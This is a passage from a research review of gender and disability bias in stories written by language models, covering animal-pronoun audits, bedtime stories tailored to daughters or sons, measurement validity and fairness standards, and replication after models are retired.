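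Animal stories can also test for gender bias, because a writer can call a bear "he", "she" or "it", or avoid pronouns. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) chose them for *Neutrality Bites* partly because they expected developers had not trained models to avoid stereotypes about animals. They gave six models an unfinished story in which an animal says "I must go to the river" and arrives there, and asked for up to three more sentences. They varied the animal, the destination and the temperature, and collected 23,800 completions. They also had results from 1,327 people who had completed almost the same story, always with the river as the destination.

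| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% |
| All models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |

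Overall, 2.2% of the models' animals were feminine and 40.6% were masculine. More than half of the feminine ones were cats. Changing the temperature made little difference. OLMo 3's stories about workers leaned towards women, but 78% of its gendered animals were masculine.

Finkley and colleagues argue that the models' preference for neutral language hides their male bias and nearly erases female characters. The comparison with people's stories supports part of this. In the river stories, the models used masculine pronouns less often than people did, so neutral language replaced some of the males, but it replaced far more of the females. Of the animals with a gender, 25% were feminine in people's stories and 8% in the models'.

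The survey respondents were readers of The Pudding, a data journalism site, and may not be typical storytellers. Three-sentence stories also leave little room for pronouns. Longer stories might contain fewer gender-neutral animals, though nothing suggests that the additional pronouns would mostly be feminine. Finkley and colleagues, who had no access to the companies' training methods, speculate that developers may have encouraged neutral language to prevent bias.

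### How the models portray women and men

In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that models wrote about more women than men in profiles and biographies of workers, but still described women and men differently.

Huang and colleagues' study of GPT-3.5 offers the clearest comparison with GPT-3, and it found that the gaps in appearance and power persisted. Female protagonists were also 0.13 standard deviations more positive and 0.13 less active than male ones, compared with 0.05 and 0.08 in Reddit users' stories.

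Characters of both genders had more power in GPT-3.5's stories, but the gap between them remained. The average heroine had a power score of 0.24, compared with 0.39 for the average hero and −0.38 for the average hero in stories by Reddit users. A reader who compared GPT-3.5's heroines only with characters written by people would think them unusually powerful and miss the model's tendency to give men even more power.

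Masoudian and colleagues put a trait in the prompt and measured the gender of the characters, reversing the approach of Huang and colleagues, who started with the protagonist's gender and measured the traits. They used 12 traits that psychologists have found people associate with men, such as assertiveness, and 12 that people associate with women, such as empathy.

In GPT-4o's stories, a masculine trait raised the male share of gendered words from 72% to about 76%, and a feminine trait lowered it to about 61%, so even stories about feminine traits contained more male words than female ones. Across all five models, 60.1% of the stories moved in the direction of the stereotype, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This percentage was higher for the larger, more capable models in each family.

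The male share also depended on whether the traits were pleasant. It rose when a prompt combined two unpleasant masculine traits, but with two pleasant ones it usually fell below the level for prompts with no trait. The models seem to associate good qualities with women, even qualities that people usually associate with men. Masoudian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people tend to judge women more favourably than men.

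Their method can't show which character had the trait. If "aggressive" produces a story about a boy who bullies two other boys, all three add to the male share, though only one is aggressive. A story about a girl who bullies three boys would also raise the male share, even though the aggressive character is female. The results therefore show that traits change who appears in a story, while Huang and colleagues' scores are more direct evidence of how the protagonist is portrayed.

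Gadhia and colleagues found a different kind of narrowing when they stated the worker's gender in the prompt. To measure variety, they represented the meaning of each narrative as a list of numbers and calculated how far apart the narratives for the same prompt were. The base model wrote slightly more varied narratives about women than about men. Each later stage of training increased the variety for men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, but for women by at most 0.27. After training, the narratives about women were less varied than those about men by at least 0.2 standard deviations.

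The emphasis on appearance has also persisted in children's stories by newer models. In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found 55% more appearance-related attributes when the main character was a girl than when it was a boy.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

The largest recent test of how models adapt stories to gender varied the gender of the child listening. Muthukumarana and colleagues wrote each request as if it came from a narrator, such as a mother, an uncle or a teacher, telling a bedtime story to a female or male child. Each request also named the family's country of origin and set a length of 100 to 200 words. The researchers call the two versions daughter and son, but the published template puts the gender before the word "child", so the actual wording may have been "my female child".

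The researchers requested five stories for each combination of 16 models, 35 countries, 12 narrators and two genders, or 67,200 in all. After removing refusals and failed outputs, they had 62,873. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as small open models.

The researchers mainly compared agency and communion, two broad dimensions psychologists use to describe people. Agency means pursuing one's own goals, for instance by taking the initiative, making decisions and influencing others. Communion means warmth and concern for others, as in kindness, care and cooperation. The researchers used existing dictionaries to count words related to both, and to narrower traits such as assertiveness (confidence and readiness to take charge) and sociability (friendliness).

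| Words for | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Adjusted change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |

The measure behind the last column is the log-rate ratio:

$$G = \log\frac{\rho_s}{\rho_d}$$

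Here $\rho_s$ is the rate in stories for sons and $\rho_d$ is the rate in stories for daughters. For agency, 34.88 divided by 32.14 is 1.085, and its natural logarithm is 0.082. As a percentage, this is $e^{0.082} - 1$, or 8.5%. For communion, the raw rates give a log ratio of −0.070. The adjusted figures in the table compare stories with the same model, narrator and country, which changes the communion result to −0.069.

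Subtracting the log difference for communion words (−0.069) from the one for agency words (0.082) gives 0.151, so the ratio of agency words to communion words was about 16% higher in stories for sons. The reason for the higher ratio varied by model. GPT-4.1 used fewer communion words for sons than for daughters but about as many agency words, while Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and nearly the same number of communion words.

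These differences are small in any one story. A 150-word story would contain about 5.2 agency words for a son and 4.8 for a daughter, so a parent would be unlikely to notice. But the differences are consistent. Fifteen models had enough usable stories for a separate analysis, and all of them leaned towards agency for sons, 14 of them significantly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned most strongly. When the researchers pooled the models, stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words for every narrator and every country.

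To check whether chance could explain the differences, the researchers shuffled the daughter and son labels 2,000 times among stories with the same model, narrator and country.

Career words were more than twice as common in stories for sons, but this result deserves little weight. The dictionary for career words had only eight entries, which appeared just 320 times in the whole collection, and three of the models never used any of them. The narrower traits in the table aren't separate evidence, because one word can count towards both agency and assertiveness.

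### The listener and the character

This design avoids the main causal problem with GPT-3's matched stories. The plot couldn't influence the child's gender, because the researchers set it before the model wrote anything. But the child is the listener, and the word counts cover everyone in the story. A model might give a daughter a story about a girl and make that girl gentle because she is female. Or it might associate daughters with gentle stories and write one about a kind boy or a helpful fox. Both would raise the communion score for daughters, but only the first would show that the model portrays female characters as more communal.

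The researchers could separate these explanations by labelling the main character's gender in each existing story. If girls and boys were equally gentle in stories for daughters, the difference would come from the models tailoring stories to the listener's gender. A new test could specify the gender of both the listener and the main character, for example by requesting a story for a son about a brave girl. That would also show whether asking for a heroine is enough to change the portrayal.

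### What readers noticed

Muthukumarana and colleagues asked three people to compare 50 pairs of stories, each with one for a daughter and one for a son. The readers judged which story placed more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, work and family. They agreed fairly well, scoring between 0.76 and 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, for every quality except work. Agreement on work was higher, but only 13 pairs could be used. All three readers were aged 18 to 25 and had a background in engineering, so parents might judge the stories differently.

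The word counts matched the readers' judgments well only for communion, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlations for agency (0.25), family (0.12) and ability (0.04) were not clearly different from zero. With only 50 pairs, a moderate link between agency words and what readers notice remains possible. But the finding that sons' stories have 8.5% more agency words is stronger evidence of a difference in vocabulary than of their heroes acting more independently. For example, if a wicked king commands a girl to stop, "commands" could count as an agency word even though the girl shows no agency.

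GPT Astra-6 judged the same pairs and did not do much better than the dictionaries. Its agreement with the readers' middle scores was only 0.18 to 0.36 for the four qualities with enough data, where 0 is chance agreement.

### A failed search for the cause inside a model

The researchers also looked for a cause inside Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smaller models. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers. A simple classifier given the numbers from the end of the prompt correctly identified the child as a daughter or a son at least 99.75% of the time. The numbers therefore contained the child's gender, but this result doesn't show that they affected what kind of story the model wrote.

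To test this, they took the model's activations at the last token of a daughter prompt, put them into the matching son prompt, and had the model write the story. If those activations controlled the stereotypes, the son's story should have become more like a daughter's. For comparison, they made random changes of the same size. They tested swaps from daughter to son and from son to daughter at three layers, for both agency and communion, which made 12 comparisons. None of the swaps had a reliably different effect from the random changes.

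The unaltered stories still differed in both agency and communion, so the failed swap doesn't show that the child's gender had no effect inside the model. The swap replaced the numbers for only the last token of the prompt, at one layer. The model could still use the original gender from the earlier tokens as it generated the story, which may have been enough to undo the change. A stronger test would replace the numbers for the gender word and every token after it.

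## What a story score does and does not say about harm

A story audit can show that a model writes differently about two groups of people. To show that the difference is harmful, researchers also have to choose what to compare the stories with and explain who is worse off. The GPT-3 audits provide much more evidence of differences than of harm.

### One result, four standards

Suppose women are the main characters in 30% of a model's stories about engineers. Whether this counts as bias depends on what we compare it with, as the table shows with invented figures.

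| Standard | Share of women | Verdict on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | Too few women |
| Engineers in published novels | 20% | More women than in fiction |
| Engineers in the workforce | 15% | Twice the real share |
| What women engineers say | No single figure | Depends on how the stories portray them |

Equal shares of men and women is the simplest standard, and it suits a prompt that doesn't specify gender. Under this standard, a surplus of women is also bias, so the newer models that make most workers female would fail too.

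A comparison with human writing can make the same gap look smaller. Huang and colleagues found a power gap in GPT-3.5's stories that is 0.15 standard deviations when measured against equality, but only 0.08 when measured against Reddit users' stories, which have a gap of their own.

Workforce statistics vary by country and year. They are also an odd standard for a bedtime story about a girl who grows up to be an engineer, because she would start work about 20 years from now.

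Women engineers might care less about the 30% share of women in the stories than about what those characters do. If every woman has to prove herself to doubtful male colleagues, raising the share to 50% would only produce more of these stories. For disability, judging stories by what matters to the people they portray can even reverse the verdict. The disabled people who judged LaMDA's stories accepted negative ones if they were realistic, but a test that requires equal sentiment would count those stories as biased.

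Muthukumarana and colleagues acknowledge that their word counts can't show whether a model breaks their rule that a child's gender should not restrict the stories. Stories for daughters have fewer agency words, but more than 98% of them have at least one, so the models did not leave agency out. To show a restriction, researchers would need evidence about what the characters get to do.

### Saying what bias means before measuring it

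Of the 146 papers on bias that Blodgett and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave only a vague reason for studying it or none at all. The papers' methods also often did not match their stated reasons. Thirty papers mentioned the unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some justified studying stereotypes by suggesting that they could later affect how job applications are filtered, but did not test for this effect.

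Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. For example, GPT-3's focus on heroines' looks might teach girls that looks matter most, insult women, or frustrate a novelist who wants a different kind of heroine. Lucy and Bamman's appearance score alone can't establish any of these harms. Researchers would need to study girls' beliefs for the first, ask women what they think of the stories for the second, and test how easily a writer can steer the model for the third.

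In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct, the idea researchers want to measure, from the numbers used to measure it. One of their examples is software that selects patients for extra medical care in the United States. Many such programs used the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needed. Black patients' care had cost less than that of white patients with similar needs, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, only 18% of the patients selected by one program were Black.

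In the gender audit, the construct is a character's power, and the stand-in is the similarity between the words describing the character and a list of words for strength. Jacobs and Wallach use height to explain how a measurement can go wrong:

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

Here $h$ is a person's true height, $\hat{h}_n$ is one measurement of it, and $\epsilon_n$ is the error. Errors from a ruler tend to cancel out over many measurements, but errors in dating-profile heights don't, because men exaggerate more often than women and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would still overstate the height gap between men and women.

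Lucy and Bamman's sample of 107,700 stories reduces random error, but it can't correct an error that depends on gender, such as a power score that treats a verb as strong because the verb usually describes men.

Researchers often check a new measure by comparing it with another. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this can create false confidence if nobody has properly tested the other measure. Two power scores based on word embeddings could agree because both link men with strength. Readers' judgments are a more independent check, and in the bedtime stories they matched the counts of agency words only weakly.

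Better measurement can't settle which standard is right. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Someone who wants 50% of fictional engineers to be women and someone who wants 15% may agree on every measurement of the stories and still disagree about values. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate those values openly instead of hiding them in a formula.

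### Bias in one task does not predict bias in another

Even a sound measure of bias in stories may reveal little about other uses of the same model. The published version of the study by Lum and colleagues covers nine models, adding GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B to the original seven. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers calculated the share of male and female results, then combined the occupations in three ways:

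$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o |p^m_o - p^f_o|$$

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p^m_o - p^f_o)$$

$$\text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p^s_o - p^a_o)$$

$O$ is the number of occupations, and $p^m_o$ and $p^f_o$ are the male and female shares for occupation $o$. $p^s_o$ is the share for the gender of most people in the job, and $p^a_o$ is the share for the other gender. A higher neutrality score means more bias, despite the name.

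The three measures can rank models differently, as an invented example with only two jobs shows.

| Model's behaviour | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of engineers and half of nurses are men | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All engineers are men, all nurses are women | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All engineers and nurses are men | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All engineers and nurses are women | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The next table shows the rank correlation between the short-sentence test and each of the longer writing tasks. A correlation of 1 means that both tests rank the models in the same order, and −1 means that they rank them in reverse order.

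| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. But the short-sentence test worked on only seven models, because the providers of GPT-4 and Mixtral did not give access to the probabilities it needs. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant. The study therefore gives developers no reason to rely on short tests, but it can't rule out a moderate relationship, especially for skew in bedtime stories.

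Scores on one writing task did not predict scores on another either. Averaged over the three measures, the correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and user profiles, 0.06 between bedtime stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises. A company that wants to use a model to screen job applicants should therefore test it on screening, whatever its score in a story audit. Lum and colleagues apply the same advice to their own tests, saying that a teacher worried about gender balance in teaching materials should test the exact intended use.

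### Models that pass direct tests of bias

A model can also do well on questions that are obviously about prejudice and still associate groups with stereotypes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

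They then asked GPT-4 and seven other models to assign each word in a list to one of two groups. In one example, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after the names of 14 school subjects, half of them sciences. The score was

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(g,H)}{N(g,H)+N(g,S)} + \frac{N(b,S)}{N(b,H)+N(b,S)} - 1$$

where $N(g,H)$ is the number of humanities subjects assigned to girls, $N(b,S)$ is the number of sciences assigned to boys, and the other terms follow the same pattern. GPT-4 gave girls five humanities subjects and two sciences, and boys the reverse, so its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 would mean no bias and 1 the strongest possible stereotype. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested, including some about gender and disability.

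The test makes a model assign every subject to either girls or boys, so it can't show how often the model would connect girls with the humanities unprompted, which a story audit can measure.

In a second test, the models' decisions matched the word lists. GPT-4 invented profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to choose Julia for weddings and Ben for management.

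Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt to see whether its associations predicted its decisions. A one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If GPT-4 would otherwise make such a decision half the time, a one-point increase would raise the rate to 73%. Putting both tasks in one prompt may have strengthened the link, because GPT-4 made the decision just after writing out its associations.

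Bai and colleagues deliberately used the same subject matter in both tests, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with Lum and colleagues'. They suggest that a bias test predicts decisions better the more closely it resembles those decisions. That supports both using story audits to study stories and making the prompts resemble what users actually request.

Bai and colleagues found less bias when GPT-4 evaluated one person at a time than when it compared two. Most story audits cover one main character per story, so they may miss stereotypes that appear only when a woman and a man are in the same story. Researchers could test this by requesting stories in which Julia and Ben run a company together and counting how many decisions each of them makes.

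### What readers take from stories

None of the GPT-3 audits tested whether the stories changed anyone's beliefs. Lum and colleagues suggest that bedtime stories could influence which jobs children think are open to them, but they test only the models and call for studies with people. Muthukumarana and colleagues also assume that bedtime stories can shape children's views of social roles, but they measure only the stories.

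Researchers could randomly assign families to receive stories written for daughters or for sons, whatever the child's gender, and later ask the children who makes a good leader. The stories should come from a model, because a result based on stories that a researcher had made strongly stereotyped would not carry over to the much smaller differences that audits usually find.

Those differences are small, so the experiment would need many children. At the rates Muthukumarana and colleagues found, a child who heard one 150-word story every night for a year would hear about 150 more agency words in the sons' version, out of roughly 55,000 words. If this changed the children's answers by a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 1,600 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect of half a standard deviation would require only about 63 in each group.

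An easier approach is to ask readers what they object to, as Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues (2023) did in *FairPrism*. Three people read each of 5,000 texts by language models, including davinci and text-davinci-002, and rated how much it stereotyped or demeaned a group based on gender or sexuality. The 206 readers were roughly representative of the US population.

The readers' instructions distinguished mentioning a stereotype from endorsing it. For example, a writer who wonders why anyone thinks women belong in the kitchen has brought up a stereotype, but is probably criticising it. A score based on individual words would probably not reflect this difference, so a story that criticises sexism might score as sexist.

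Fleisig and colleagues also argue that "Women are terrible at math" spreads a stereotype further than "Sally is terrible at math", because it makes a claim about all women. Fiction is mostly about individual characters like Sally, so its stereotypes lie mainly in how much more often a model writes such a story about women than about men.

### Whether harm requires an effect

Blodgett and colleagues see a stereotyped portrayal as harmful in itself because language helps keep some groups above others. On this view, a demeaning text is part of unequal treatment even if nobody can trace a later decision to it.

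The opposing view is that a portrayal is harmful only if it makes someone worse off, for example by changing what a girl believes she can do. The main argument for this view is that researchers need some way to tell serious problems from trivial ones, since a statistically significant gap in a large set of stories may have no effect on anyone. Critics reply that effects on beliefs build up slowly from many sources, so waiting for proof could mean ignoring real harm for years.

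The first view is most convincing when the text itself is objectionable. A disabled reader needs no experiment to object to the story in which a girl carries a man in a wheelchair across the street. The view is less convincing for small statistical gaps. GPT-3's stories about heroines contained 14 more family words per thousand than its stories about heroes, and no reader could identify one story that did the harm. One can still say that the stories as a whole misrepresent women, but it is hard to say how much the gap matters without evidence about readers.

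The GPT-3 studies are laboratory audits, not reports of users who were hurt. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 118* shows that a record of harm can rest on similar evidence. That entry concerns religion rather than gender or disability. It covers GPT-3's tendency to associate Muslims with violence, and its description mentions the model casting a Muslim actor as a terrorist. Its supporting reports are a research paper and two press articles. The database classifies the harm as intangible, which fits the view that a portrayal can be harmful in itself.

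### Repeating the audits after the models are gone

OpenAI shut down davinci and text-davinci-002 in January 2024 as planned, according to its *Deprecations*, a list of retired models. Some customers of Microsoft's cloud service kept access for a few more months. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, the retirement date for both models was June 14, 2024, and existing installations of text-davinci-002 would run until then.

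A researcher who reran an old script after the shutdown could have tested the wrong model by accident, because OpenAI had announced that software requesting "davinci" would automatically switch to davinci-002. OpenAI later scheduled davinci-002 to shut down on September 28, 2026, along with the model it had recommended in place of text-davinci-002.

Later audits face the same problem. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's older list with those that OpenAI published in November 2026.

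| Model | Audit | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | Lum and colleagues | March 26, 2026 |
| GPT-4o (last versions) | Chen and colleagues, Masoudian and colleagues | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | Muthukumarana and colleagues | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | Finkley and colleagues | April 1, 2027 |

Models that anyone can download, such as OLMo 3, don't have this problem as long as someone keeps a copy.

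Researchers can still run some new tests of GPT-3 using saved text. For instance, they could show readers the stories in Shihadeh and colleagues' published data. Lucy and Bamman's online materials, *gpt3_gender*, include the program that collected the stories and a list of the books. Lucy and Bamman could not release the books, and they warn that the generated stories may also contain copyrighted text.

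*FairPrism* contains 1,250 texts by davinci and a smaller GPT-3 model, and 1,250 by text-davinci-002, all rated by readers. Fleisig and colleagues chose similar numbers of texts from five levels of predicted toxicity, so the share of stereotyped texts in the collection doesn't measure how often GPT-3 wrote them. Researchers can use the ratings to test whether a classifier or a model judge detects the stereotypes that people notice.

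Saved collections of GPT-3's writing contain only its responses to the prompts people used, so nobody can now check whether the model would have written more positively about a blind person in a full story than in a 20-word fragment.
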